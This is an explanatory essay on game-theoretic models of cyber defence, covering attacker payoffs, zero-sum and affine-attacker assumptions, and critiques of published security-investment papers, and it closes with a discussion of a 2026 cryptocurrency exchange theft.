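# How security games model what cyber attackers want, and what happens when their values differ from the defender's

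## Security games, payoffs and what an attacker wants

Security games are mathematical models of a contest between a defender, who spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker, who chooses which of them to attack. They belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The best-known applications protect physical targets. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a program based on a security game, to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights. Researchers apply the same ideas to computer networks, where the target may be a customer database or a wireless channel, and the protection may be an analyst's working hours or money.

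Hackers change their strategy in response to what a firm invests in. A firm that ignores this could estimate how often each kind of attack comes, multiply by the damage, and buy protection where the product is largest, much as it would insure against hail. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, call that method incomplete because it leaves out the hackers' response. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes a similar point about poker and chess, where a player who foresees the opponent's best reply does much better than one who assumes that the opponent will make a given move with a given probability.

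To predict how a hacker will respond to a firm's defences, a modeller has to put a number on what the hacker gains from each attack. Many modellers use the firm's own losses because those figures are the most readily available. But the hacker may care about something else, such as money, secrets, an audience or a political cause.

### One analyst, two targets

Suppose a firm has a customer database and a public website, and one security analyst who can watch only one of them each night. An attacker strikes one of them. If the analyst is watching that target, the attack fails and nobody gains or loses anything. Otherwise the outcome depends on the target, and the attacker's gain also depends on what the attacker wants.

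| Outcome | Firm's payoff | Payoff to an attacker who wants damage | Payoff to an attacker who wants notoriety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the unwatched database | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Attack on the unwatched website | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| Attack on the watched target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one player. The firm would much rather lose its website for a day than its customers' records. The damage-seeker also considers the records the more important target, but the notoriety-seeker prefers the website, because a defaced website is far more visible than a copied database.

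If the analyst always watches the database, the damage-seeker's *best response*, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does, is to attack the website, and the firm loses 3. If the analyst always watches the website, the best response is to attack the database, and the firm loses 6. The firm can do better by choosing at random. If the analyst watches the database with probability *c*, the damage-seeker's average payoff is 6(1 − *c*) from attacking the database and 3*c* from attacking the website. These are equal when *c* is two-thirds, and the firm then loses 2 on average whichever target is attacked. A randomised choice like this is a *mixed strategy*, and the probability that a target is protected is its *coverage*.

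The general definition has the same shape. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define the defender's expected payoff by a sum over the targets, which rearranges to

$$D = \sum_i q_i \left[ L_i + p_i \,(S_i - L_i) \right]$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the attacker picks target number $i$, $p_i$ is that target's coverage, $L_i$ is the defender's payoff when an attack there meets no protection, and $S_i$ is the payoff when it does. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form with the attacker's own numbers in it. The definition carries one restriction on those numbers: protecting a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. (A hacker who wanted the police to make an arrest would break it.) Nothing else ties the attacker's payoffs to the defender's.

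A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as with the firm and the damage-seeker. It is *general-sum* when the payoffs need not mirror each other, as with the firm and the notoriety-seeker. Fields differ in which kind they use. Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) surveyed work on computer networks in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* and found that most of the security games set one attacker against one defender and that researchers analysed them as zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues, whose examples come from airports and flights, state that the deployed games are not zero-sum. They cite the risk analyst Vicki Bier, who observed that an attacker's payoff can depend on the cost of mounting the attack and on the target's propaganda value, neither of which need matter much to the defender.

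The best defence depends on which attacker the firm expects. Suppose the firm plans for the damage-seeker, so its analyst watches the database two nights in three, but the attacker is the notoriety-seeker. The website now offers this attacker 4 on average and the database less than 1, so the attacker chooses the website. The firm loses 2 on average, as it had planned, but its analyst spends most nights watching a database this attacker barely wants. If the analyst instead watches the website on 74% of nights, the notoriety-seeker still slightly prefers the website (1.56 against 1.48), and the firm's average loss drops to 0.78. Knowing the attacker's values therefore greatly reduces the loss, but the firm has to be right about them. A damage-seeker facing the same defence would attack the database, and the firm would lose 4.44 on average.

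### Who moves first, and who has to know what

So far the attacker has known the coverage. When neither side sees the other's choice in advance, the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium between the firm and the notoriety-seeker, the analyst watches the database one night in four, the attacker chooses the database one time in three, and the firm loses 2 on average. The attacker has to randomise too, because if the firm could count on an attack on the website, it would post the analyst there every night.

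In a *Stackelberg equilibrium* the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. The firm commits to the same coverage, with the analyst on the database one night in four and on the website the other three. The notoriety-seeker then finds both targets worth 1.5. By convention the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, which is reasonable because slightly more coverage of the database would make the attacker prefer the website anyway. The attacker therefore always chooses the website, and the firm loses only 0.75 on average.

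The coverage comes out the same for a general reason. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, provided that a guard who can protect some set of targets can also protect any part of that set. A defender who cannot tell whether the attacker is watching can therefore use the Stackelberg strategy in either case. This guarantee fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as hackers often can. It also fails in other kinds of games. In one small example, a player gets 1 by moving at the same time as the opponent but 2.5 by committing to toss a coin between two actions. In zero-sum games the two models give the same result, so against the damage-seeker the firm covers the database two-thirds of the time and loses 2 under either one.

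In the Stackelberg model, the attacker needs to know only the defender's coverage, which patient surveillance might reveal, while the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, which are hard to find out. In the Nash model, the attacker must know the defender's payoffs as well. Korzhyk and colleagues think this assumption is much harder to justify and suggest it may be why the deployed systems use Stackelberg games.

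### Rational, about what?

The 6 and the 2 in the table show that this attacker prefers one outcome to another. They are not dollar amounts or a judgement about whether notoriety is worth having. When outcomes depend on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because the attacker may have to weigh a likely small prize against an unlikely large one. The units still do not matter, since multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten, or adding five to each, changes none of that player's choices.

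A *rational attacker* chooses the action that best serves the attacker's own payoff, whatever that payoff rewards. A burglar after cash can be rational, and so can a vandal or a protester willing to go to prison for the cause. Manshaei and colleagues give an example from radio networks, where a selfish user wants a better connection and a jammer gains when other people's connections get worse. Modellers represent the jammer as a player with a different kind of payoff function. A player's *value system* is what the player cares about, and so how the player ranks the outcomes. Rationality concerns how well the player pursues those values.

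An unexpected attack doesn't always mean that the defender has misjudged the attacker's values. Suppose the analyst splits the nights evenly between the two targets and the attacker hits the website. The attacker may want notoriety, in which case the website was the better choice, worth 3 on average against 1 for the database. Or the attacker may want damage but wrongly believe that the analyst watches the database nine nights in ten, and so expect 2.7 from the website and 0.6 from the database. Or the attacker may want damage, know the coverage and still choose badly, taking an average of 1.5 when the database offered 3. The attack is consistent with all three explanations, but they call for different defences. If the attacker wants notoriety, the firm should move the analyst towards the website. If the attacker wants damage and was misinformed, that move would be a mistake, because a little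 more reconnaissance will send the next attack to the database.

Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, sort a defender's doubts along almost the same lines. Their categories are the attacker's payoffs, the defender's strategy (the guards may not carry out the plan, and the attacker may misperceive what they do) and the attacker's rationality. They criticise earlier researchers for building separate methods for each, although a real defender usually faces several at once. They also report that, for the purpose of computing a defence, two models of an imperfectly rational attacker are special cases of uncertainty about payoffs. In one, the attacker may pick any target whose payoff is within a fixed margin of the best, and in the other, any target at all. A cautious defence can therefore be computed the same way whether the attacker has unusual preferences or poor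 judgement, but forecasting the next attack requires telling the two apart.

### "Different value systems"

Wang, Chaudhury and Rao (2008) argue in *A Value-at-Risk Approach to Information Security Investment* that a model can hardly capture the rationality of hackers, who "may be motivated by different value systems". The quotation is taken from Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, which cites it while defending its own game between a small firm and a hacker. Wang, Chaudhury and Rao (2005) had published nearly the same sentence in *An Extreme Value Approach to Information Technology Security Investment*, adding that hackers "may be rational, but not in our terms". That paper lists the problem as one of two main faults in existing models of security spending. The other is that an average loss is a poor guide to rare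 disasters.

The 2008 sentence runs rationality and values together, so a reader could take it to mean that hackers are irrational and game theory is useless against them. Fielder and colleagues read it more narrowly. They think Wang, Chaudhury and Rao accept calling the attacker rational but reject giving the attacker values like the defender's. The 2005 wording supports this reading, since "rational, but not in our terms" describes the notoriety-seeker exactly. But the 2005 paper goes further, adding that a defender can hardly know a hacker's cost function, meaning what it takes the hacker to mount the attack. Without knowing this, someone could guess a hacker's motive correctly and still get the attack wrong.

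Their own answer was to stop modelling the attacker's choices. The 2005 paper treats the level of attack as an external condition, like the temperature. A system fails when the attack level exceeds what the firm has invested in security, so the firm needs to know how bad the worst days will be. The paper estimates this from past records, using the statistics of extreme events, and illustrates the method with daily traffic data from a regional bank. The 2008 note applies the same approach to a large financial institution in the north-eastern United States. It uses the institution's activity data and interviews with its security managers to simulate daily losses and estimate the size of the rare, very bad ones. The firm then invests according to its appetite for risk. Because the method doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, errors in estimating them can't affect the result.

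Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue identified the drawback in the same year. Hackers respond to a firm's security spending, but a model that takes the attack level as given leaves out that response. Motive also still matters to some extent. Wang and colleagues, considering why the worst attacks might follow different statistical patterns at different organisations, suggest that terrorists are drawn to assets of high value or to those whose loss would most harm the public. That is a claim about what attackers want, and a bank could learn little about it from past traffic if its attackers changed.

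Modellers who keep the attacker in the game have responded to the objection in several ways. The simplest is to ignore it and assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. An *affine attacker* has a payoff equal to the defender's loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. This allows for a thief who gets less out of stolen data than the victim loses, but the attacker still ranks the targets in the same order as the defender. Other modellers give the attacker a separate set of payoffs for each motive, as in the notoriety column of the table. A *cost-benefit attacker* weighs the expected reward against effort, expense and risk, and so may leave a rich target alone because attacking it is too much work.

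A defender who does not know which attacker they face can assign probabilities to several *attacker types*, each with its own payoffs. In *adversarial risk analysis*, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's payoffs and beliefs and uses them to forecast the attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in counter-terrorism the data to support such probabilities may not exist. They prefer to assume only that each payoff lies within some range, and to prepare for the worst case within that range.

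None of these changes affects how well the attacker chooses. Modellers represent imperfect choices with *quantal response*, a rule from behavioural economics under which the attacker chooses better options more often but not always. If the analyst splits the nights evenly, a damage-seeking attacker who follows this rule would usually attack the database and occasionally the website.

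## The attacker's payoff as a scaled copy of the defender's loss: a small firm's security budget

A firm that faces an affine attacker, such as a thief who sells every stolen file for the same fraction of its value to the firm, can work out its defence from its own losses without knowing the fraction. Researchers in London and Brighton used this result to help small and medium-sized firms decide how to spend their security budgets. *Cybersecurity Games and Investments* (Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues, 2014) introduced the main game. Fielder and colleagues analysed it in the 2015 paper that quotes the "different value systems" remark, and *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2016) tried it on a larger case.

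### What the firm can lose

The firm's security manager chooses among *controls*, protective measures such as patching software or limiting administrator accounts, and can run each at several levels. For example, scanning for weaknesses in real time is a higher level than scanning at regular intervals. The attacker uses *commodity attacks*, built from tools that anyone can buy online. A *target* is a vulnerability at a particular depth, or zone of the network, and deeper zones hold more confidential data. The same software flaw is therefore one target on the public web server and another in the private network.

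If the firm runs a control at level $l$ and the attacker strikes target $t$, the expected damage is

$$S(l,t) = I(t)\,T(t)\,[1 - E(l,t)]$$

Here $I$ is the impact of a successful attack, $T$ is a threat value for the target, and $E$ is the effectiveness of the control protecting it. Effectiveness never reaches 1, because attackers may know of flaws that nobody has had time to fix. Impact, threat and damage are scores, not dollar amounts. With an impact of 5, a threat value of 4 and a control that stops 60% of attacks, the damage is 5 × 4 × 0.4 = 8.

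Fielder and colleagues suggest that the threat value could reflect how often attackers go for a target. But solving the game also determines how often the attacker chooses each target, so such a threat value counts the attacker's preferences twice. In the 2016 case study, they also adjust the scores for how easily an attacker can find and carry out each attack, to make easy attacks more attractive. The model therefore includes some of the attacker's effort, but only through the firm's own losses.

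Controls also have an *indirect cost*, $C(l)$, which covers slower computers, irritated staff and time spent retraining. It depends on the level the firm chooses, not on which target the attacker hits. The purchase price is separate and matters only when the firm has to fit its controls into a budget.

The signs in the published payoffs are inconsistent. The 2015 and 2016 papers both give the defender $S - C$ and the attacker $-S + C$, which, read literally, means that the firm gains from being damaged. Treating $S$ as negative would fix the payoffs, but it would reverse a lemma about the attacker's choice, so that the attacker prefers the target with less damage. The text describes the firm's overall loss as the damage plus the indirect cost. The consistent version therefore gives the firm $-S - C$ and, if the game is zero-sum, gives the attacker $S + C$.

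As with the analyst and the two targets, the firm may do best by mixing its options. Fielder and colleagues interpret a mixture of 30% real-time and 70% regular scanning as advice to scan the most important 30% of devices in real time and the rest regularly. This is practical, but it doesn't quite match the equilibrium. A mixed strategy works because the attacker cannot tell which level of protection a given attack will meet, and an attacker who learns which devices get only regular scanning can target them.

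### Why they chose a zero-sum game

Fielder and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because, they argue, any other game needs a specific model of the threat. The model would have to reflect that the cost of an attack depends on the attacker, and that a criminal, a hacktivist and a spy each see the targets differently. Fielder and colleagues decided not to build such profiles. They assumed only that the attacker buys tools online, and they write that "we have not postulated anything about their motivations".

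A zero-sum payoff still implies a motivation, since it represents an attacker who wants to do the firm as much damage as possible. But the zero-sum game gives a firm that knows nothing about its attackers a sensible way to be cautious. A *maximin strategy* is the defence that makes the defender's own worst outcome as good as possible, and a *minimax strategy* is the defence that makes the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible. In a zero-sum game, both are the same as the defender's Nash equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy therefore limits the firm's expected loss against every attacker, including one who picks targets for their own reasons or for no reason.

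The ceiling has a price: against the notoriety-seeker, the firm that had planned for a damage-seeker lost 2 on average instead of 0.78.

### A tenth of the value

Fielder and colleagues anticipate two criticisms of their zero-sum game: the attacker's gain generally differs from the firm's loss, and the attacker gains nothing from the firm's indirect costs. They answer the first with a correct lemma about attackers whose payoff is an affine function of the firm's loss.

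Let $L(p,q)$ be the firm's expected loss when it plays the mixed defence $p$ and the attacker plays the mixed attack $q$. An affine attacker receives $\alpha L + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive. If this attacker compares $q$ with some other attack $q'$, the difference in payoff is

$$[\alpha L(p,q) + \beta] - [\alpha L(p,q') + \beta] = \alpha\,[L(p,q) - L(p,q')]$$

The constant cancels and $\alpha$ cannot change the sign. Whatever the defence, an affine attacker prefers $q$ exactly when a pure damage-seeker would, so the two have the same best responses. The firm's payoff function does not change, so the equilibria are also the same. The same argument holds when the firm commits first and the attacker observes its defence, because the best responses agree at every level of coverage.

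Their example is a thief who sells stolen data for a tenth of its value to the firm. Suppose the firm has one guard and two targets. Losing the first costs 100, losing the second costs 50, and an attack on a guarded target does nothing. If the guard covers the first target with probability $p$ and the second target otherwise, an attack on the first costs the firm $100(1-p)$ on average and an attack on the second costs $50p$. These are equal when $p$ is two-thirds, and the expected loss is then 33.3 wherever the attacker strikes. The thief's expected payoffs, $10(1-p)$ and $5p$, are also equal when $p$ is two-thirds, so the guard's schedule stays the same even though the thief earns only 3.33 on average.

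The lemma needs one exchange rate between loss and gain that applies to every target. It isn't enough for the attacker to rank the targets in the same order as the firm. Suppose the thief could get 10 for the first target but only 2 for the second. The ranking would be the same, but the thief would be indifferent only when $10(1-p) = 2p$, which puts the guard on the first target five-sixths of the time.

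Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, proved that in any *adversarial* game, one player's payoff must be a positive multiple of the other's loss plus a constant. A game is adversarial, or strictly competitive, if one player prefers one pair of strategies to another exactly when the opponent has the opposite preference, mixed strategies included. Game theorists had treated the result as known since the 1950s, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no published proof and gave the first ones, for games with finitely many actions. Khan and colleagues extended their result.

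The words "mixed strategies included" are essential, as the thief who gets 10 or 2 shows. The firm loses 50 on average if he attacks the first target when it is guarded half the time, and it also loses 50 if he attacks the second target when it is unguarded. The firm is indifferent between the two, but the thief prefers the first, which is worth 5 to him on average rather than 2. So an affine attacker is a much narrower assumption than "an attacker who likes what the defender dislikes". Records of real attacks are needed to show whether the rate of gain to loss stays fixed in practice.

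### Costs that only one side pays

The second criticism concerned indirect costs. In the zero-sum game the attacker receives $S + C$, so the attacker gains from the firm's indirect costs, such as slow computers. Fielder and colleagues try to deal with this in a further lemma. They conclude that a game in which the indirect cost is a multiple of the damage minus a constant, $C = \kappa S - \mu$, has the same solution as the original game.

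Their proof doesn't work. It begins by comparing the firm's defences on $S - \kappa S - \mu$, then drops $\kappa S$ in the next line. This is harmless if $\kappa$ is less than 1, because the comparison has the same result either way. The next step is a worse error, because it replaces the constant $\mu$ with $C$, which changes with the level of the control in the original game. The game includes $C$ for that reason, since a cost that was the same at every level could never affect the firm's choice.

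The premise is also very restrictive. Damage depends on the target and indirect cost doesn't, so one can be a multiple of the other only if, at any given level, an attack does the same damage to every target. Even then, the corrected signs make the firm's total loss $(1+\kappa)S - \mu$, so the firm should act as though indirect costs did not exist. But in the 2015 case study, removing indirect costs changes the solution to each control's game to the highest level.

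A simpler reply to the criticism is that a term depending only on the defender's choice never changes how the attacker ranks targets, so the firm can keep it in the attacker's payoff or drop it. For example, if strict limits on which programs staff may run cost the firm 4 in lost work, the attacker's payoff in the zero-sum game rises by 4 for both the database and the website, and the attacker's preference between them stays the same.

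Heyman and Gupta (2019) prove the general rule in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*. They had looked for a published proof and found none. Multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number and adding any term that depends only on the other player's choice does not change the game's equilibria. The added term cancels when the player compares two of their own options, because it is the same for both. Together with the lemma on affine attackers, this rule covers a thief who earns a tenth of the damage and nothing from the firm's lost productivity.

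A cost of attacking is different because it depends on the attacker's choice. Suppose the earlier thief, with payoffs of 10 and 5, needs a tool costing 3 to attack the first target and pays for it whether or not the guard is there. The thief is now indifferent between the targets when $10(1-p) - 3 = 5p$, so $p = 7/15$, or 0.467. The tool's price helps deter the thief from the first target, so the guard can spend more time on the second. The firm's losses at each target have not changed, but its exposure now depends on which one is attacked.

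| Guard's coverage of the first target | Expected loss if the attacker strikes the first target | Expected loss if the attacker strikes the second target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 (no attack cost) | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.467 (attack cost of 3) | 53.3 | 23.3 |

The firm's gain from the second row depends on who moves first. When both sides choose at the same time, the equilibrium has the thief attacking the first target one time in three, because only that mixture leaves the firm willing to divide the guard's time. The firm's average loss is then 33.3, the same as before, so knowing about the tool does not reduce its loss. If the firm commits to its coverage and the thief observes it, slightly more protection on the first target leads the thief to attack the second, and the loss falls to about 23.3. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives another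 example from this family of games in which committing first gives the leader a higher payoff than the simultaneous equilibrium does.

If the firm keeps the guard on the first target two-thirds of the time, it loses 33.3 whichever attacker it faces. Lower coverage could save it 10, but an attacker who already owns the tool, or who wants to hurt the firm regardless of the price, will strike the first target. The firm will then lose 53.3, which is 20 more. Lower coverage therefore reduces the expected loss only if the chance of such an attack is below one in three.

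### How far a zero-sum game can stretch

The game with the tool is no longer adversarial, since the thief cares about a cost that means nothing to the firm. It still has the same equilibria as a certain zero-sum game. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, defined the class of games for which this is possible, and Korzhyk and colleagues state their condition as follows. Write the defender's payoffs as a table $A$ and the attacker's as a table $B$, with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. The game is *strategically zero-sum* if there are positive numbers $u$ and $v$ for which

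$$uA + vB = U + V$$

where the entries of $U$ depend only on the row and the entries of $V$ only on the column. In an ordinary zero-sum game the sum $A + B$ is zero everywhere. Moulin and Vial allow a rescaling first, and then allow whatever remains to be made up of terms that only one player controls.

With $u = 1$ and $v = 10$, the game with the tool passes the test. The sum is −30 when the thief attacks the first target and 0 when the thief attacks the second, so it depends only on the column. Moving that −30 into the firm's payoffs gives the equivalent zero-sum game.

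| Guard's position | Target attacked | Thief's payoff | Firm's real loss | Firm's loss in the equivalent zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | −3 | 0 | −30 |
| Second | First | 7 | 100 | 70 |
| First | Second | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is ten times the thief's payoff. Solving this substitute game gives the coverage of 0.467 and guarantees a loss of no more than 23.3. But in the substitute game, the firm receives a credit of 30 each time the thief attacks the first target. The real firm receives no such credit, so its loss can reach 53.3. A firm could therefore compute the equilibrium correctly and still mistake 23.3 for a limit on its real loss.

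The substitution is easy to miss in a table of payoffs. Heyman and Gupta disguise rock-paper-scissors by doubling one player's payoffs, quadrupling the other's, and adding terms to each player's payoffs that only the opponent controls. The result does not look like a zero-sum game, but each player should still choose each move a third of the time. Their algorithm finds the ratio between the two scalings, checks whether the remainder splits in the way Moulin and Vial require, and, if so, recovers a zero-sum game. It took an average of 3.6 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer for games with 10,000 options on each side.

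Every security game with one guard and two targets meets the condition, including the first example's game against the notoriety-seeker, where $u = 8$ and $v = 9$. With three or more targets, the condition requires the ratio of what guarding a target saves the firm to what it takes from the attacker to be the same at every target. An attack cost that is the same whether or not the attack succeeds doesn't affect this ratio, so it can differ between targets. A thief who gets a tenth of the value of one target and half the value of another violates the condition if there are three or more targets.

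Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in any security game with a single attack, even one where the attacker's payoffs are not a scaled copy of the defender's losses, the defender's Nash strategies are the same as in a zero-sum game built from the *attacker's* payoffs. Only the attack probabilities differ between the two games. In the example, the coverage of 0.467 depends on the thief's 10, 5 and 3, not on the firm's 100 and 50. A firm that builds a zero-sum game from its own losses is therefore using them to estimate the attacker's payoffs. That estimate works as well as the true payoffs if the attacker is affine. Otherwise it may be poor, though the ceiling on the firm's expected loss still holds.

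### Choosing controls on a budget

In 2015 Fielder and colleagues compared three ways for a firm to choose security controls within a fixed budget once the payoffs are set. The first was a single large game in which each of the firm's options is an affordable package of controls. The second was a *knapsack* algorithm, which picks the best set of items that fits under a limit, in this case the budget. The third was a hybrid that solves a small game for each control and passes the solutions to the knapsack algorithm. The test case had seven controls, twelve vulnerabilities and three network depths, and they scored each method by the expected damage at the weakest target. This measure assumes that the attacker goes wherever the firm is hurt most.

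The large game did best on small budgets, but its recommendations were awkward to follow. With a budget of 18, out of the 82 needed to buy everything, it recommended a random mixture of four packages. The hybrid did better on larger budgets, especially when indirect costs were high. Without indirect costs, the hybrid and the plain knapsack gave identical answers. In a similar test with thirteen vulnerabilities, reported in 2016, all three methods eventually levelled off at about the same damage. The hybrid's main advantage is therefore that it can handle large problems, whereas the single large game would need around $10^{15}$ options for 27 controls and 36 attacks.

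On that larger case, Fielder and colleagues checked the hybrid against Cyber Essentials, the UK government's list of five basic protections for smaller organisations: firewalls, access control, secure configuration, malware protection and patching. The hybrid selected four of the five with the smallest of three budgets and all five with the two larger ones. It left part of the largest budget unspent because further controls would have caused more disruption than they were worth. When the researchers cut indirect costs to a tenth, the hybrid added lists of permitted programs and websites, along with penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in.

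The agreement with official advice is some reason to trust the tool, but it is little evidence of what attackers want. The government and the researchers both had commodity attacks in mind. All three methods also model the attacker in the same way, so a mistake about what attackers want would affect them all.

### Simulated attacks on an online shop

The group had tested an earlier model on outside figures. In *Game Theory Meets Information Security Management* (2014), Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues asked how a few system administrators should divide their time between targets. They consider a zero-sum game unrealistic because attackers and defenders judge the cost of an attack differently. But they assume that both sides value the targets in proportion, so the attacker's payoff is again an affine function of the defender's loss. Following Korzhyk and colleagues, they prove that the defender's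 Nash strategy is also a minimax strategy, and conclude that the firm's solution is optimal whatever the attacker does.

That conclusion is too strong. A minimax strategy limits the attacker's gain. It also limits the firm's loss, but only because the two are proportional here, and limiting the loss does not make it the best reply to every attacker.

Fielder and colleagues simulated an online shop with ten targets worth between $10,000 and $3 million, and a smaller shop with only the eight least valuable. One to three administrators protected the targets. An attack succeeded half the time against a target that no administrator was looking after and a fifth of the time otherwise. They set the attacker's values at 20% of the firm's. They took the frequency of attacks on each target from Hackmageddon, a website that compiles reports of cyber attacks, and Verizon's 2013 report on data breaches.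 For each case, they averaged 25 runs of 100,000 attacks.

The equilibrium defence cut average damage by between 15% and 50% compared with spreading the administrators evenly, and by between about 7% and 25% compared with giving each target time in proportion to its value. A third alternative was a defence that assumed only that the attacker's payoffs lay within certain ranges. With one administrator and eight targets, this range-based defence did 2% to 3% better than the equilibrium defence. With ten targets and one administrator the two did equally well, and with two or three administrators the equilibrium defence did about 2% to 8% better.

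The published values explain most of the gain. One target is worth $3 million and the next only $750,000. An attack on the $3 million target costs an average of $600,000 even when an administrator is protecting it, while an attack on the next costs $375,000 when nobody is. The equilibrium therefore keeps the only administrator on the $3 million target permanently, which is the same as simply guarding the most valuable target. Under the Hackmageddon frequencies, the average attack then costs about $403,000, compared with $536,000 when the administrator's time is divided according to target value and $711,000 when it is divided evenly.

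Additional administrators hardly matter to the equilibrium, because the modelled attacker always goes for the $3 million target. Many different placements are therefore equally good in the model. Fielder and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the best total expected payoff for the firm across all targets, which sends the extra staff to the next most valuable ones. They found this choice the most effective, which is unsurprising because their simulated attackers often strike the second and third targets.

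The simulated attackers hit each target with a fixed frequency, however well the firm protects it. The 20% valuation therefore doesn't affect where they strike, and by the lemma on affine attackers it doesn't affect the equilibrium defence either. Any other percentage would have produced the same comparison between the equilibrium defence and the rule of thumb, so the experiment cannot test whether attackers value targets in proportion to the firm's losses.

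The equilibrium can also look worse than a cruder plan if attackers are assumed not to respond to the defense. In the eight-target shop with one administrator, the two most valuable targets are worth $450,000 and $350,000, and the equilibrium splits the administrator's time between them roughly 65% to 35%. Under the Hackmageddon frequencies, the firm would lose about 5% less if the administrator always stayed at the $450,000 target. But real hackers adapt to what a firm protects, as Cavusoglu and colleagues stressed. An attacker who noticed that the administrator never left that target would switch to the $350,000 one, and the firm would lose an average of $175,000 per attack, compared with $138,000 at the equilibrium.

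With ten targets, the equilibrium defence would look better than it did in the simulation if attackers responded to the defences. An affine attacker who could see them would always choose the $3 million target. The expected loss would then be $600,000 under the equilibrium defence, about $970,000 when time follows value and $1.41 million when the administrator's time is spread evenly. The equilibrium defence also limits the expected loss to $600,000 against attackers with quite different values, because no other target would cost the firm that much even if it were unprotected.

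## Five real attacks: what the victim lost and what the attacker gained

By the lemma on affine attackers, the ratio of an attacker's gain to the victim's loss can be any size without doing harm, as long as it is the same at every target. The important question for the records of real attacks is therefore whether the ratio varies between targets.

There are good reasons to expect the ratio of the attacker's gain to the victim's loss to vary. In *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025) point out that a victim loses reputation and working time as well as money, and that these losses cannot be equated with the attacker's benefit. Their model therefore has separate values for the attacker's benefit, $b_a$, and the victim's assets. When the chance of punishment is negligible, attacking a defended system is worthwhile if $b_a(1-v)$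 exceeds the cost of the attack, where $v$ is the probability that the defence works. The victim's loss does not affect this condition. But attackers in the model decide only whether to attack, not whom, and the real incidents that the researchers compare with it show which kinds of organisation were attacked, not what anyone gained. Testing whether the ratio is constant requires figures for both sides from individual attacks.

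### Attacks for money

On 29 October 2026, hackers emptied wallets belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service hold TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, responsible (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Private analysts at TRM Labs reached the same conclusion in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) and pointed to a compromise of the system that signs transfers from Binance's online wallets. Binance puts the theft at $6.34 billion and the tracing firm Elliptic at $6.43 billion, because they value the coins differently.

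Every coin that left Binance's wallets arrived in the hackers', so at the moment of the theft the ratio of gain to loss was 1, not counting what Binance lost by closing for several days. The ratio soon began to fall because part of the haul was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at one dollar and can block them remotely. According to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), the issuer Tether froze stolen coins 37 minutes after they arrived, and another issuer, Circle, blocked $823 million before the hackers could convert any of it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. A day after the theft, IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) estimated that $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether might be beyond recovery.

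By 20 November, on Elliptic's figures, companies and governments had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, which left the hackers and their launderers with at most $3.58 billion, or 56% of what was stolen. Binance's loss had hardly changed, because freezing coins does not return them. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) puts the first major recovery at $28 million, less than half a per cent of the total. More may follow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that prosecutors have gone to court over another $1.1 billion as part of an effort to help Binance recover its assets.

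The freezes matter to the affine model because different coins are in effect different targets. Suppose a thief can empty only one of two wallets. One holds $800 million in stablecoins, of which the thief expects to keep 30% before the issuer freezes the rest. The other holds $500 million in bitcoin, of which the thief expects to keep 90%. The thief prefers the bitcoin, expecting to keep $450 million rather than $240 million. If the exchange eventually recovers everything the thief fails to keep, it loses those same amounts, and the two sides agree about which wallet matters more. If the coins stay frozen, the exchange loses the full $800 million or $500 million, and it will guard the stablecoins while the thief prefers the bitcoin. So even a plain theft fits the affine model only when the victim gets the frozen money back, or when issuers freeze every kind of coin equally well.

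The hackers' own earnings are harder to estimate. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, the launderers bear the risk of a freeze. A flat percentage would be the constant $\alpha$ of the lemma, but a launderer has reason to pay less for coins that an issuer can block. The FBI saw the hackers converting the stolen coins mainly into ether, which fits this reasoning.

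American officials say that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for weapons. The model still applies, because a government that needs money for missiles ranks exchanges by how much it can take from them, just as a thief would. The analysis firm Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, and Binance accounts for nearly half of that total.

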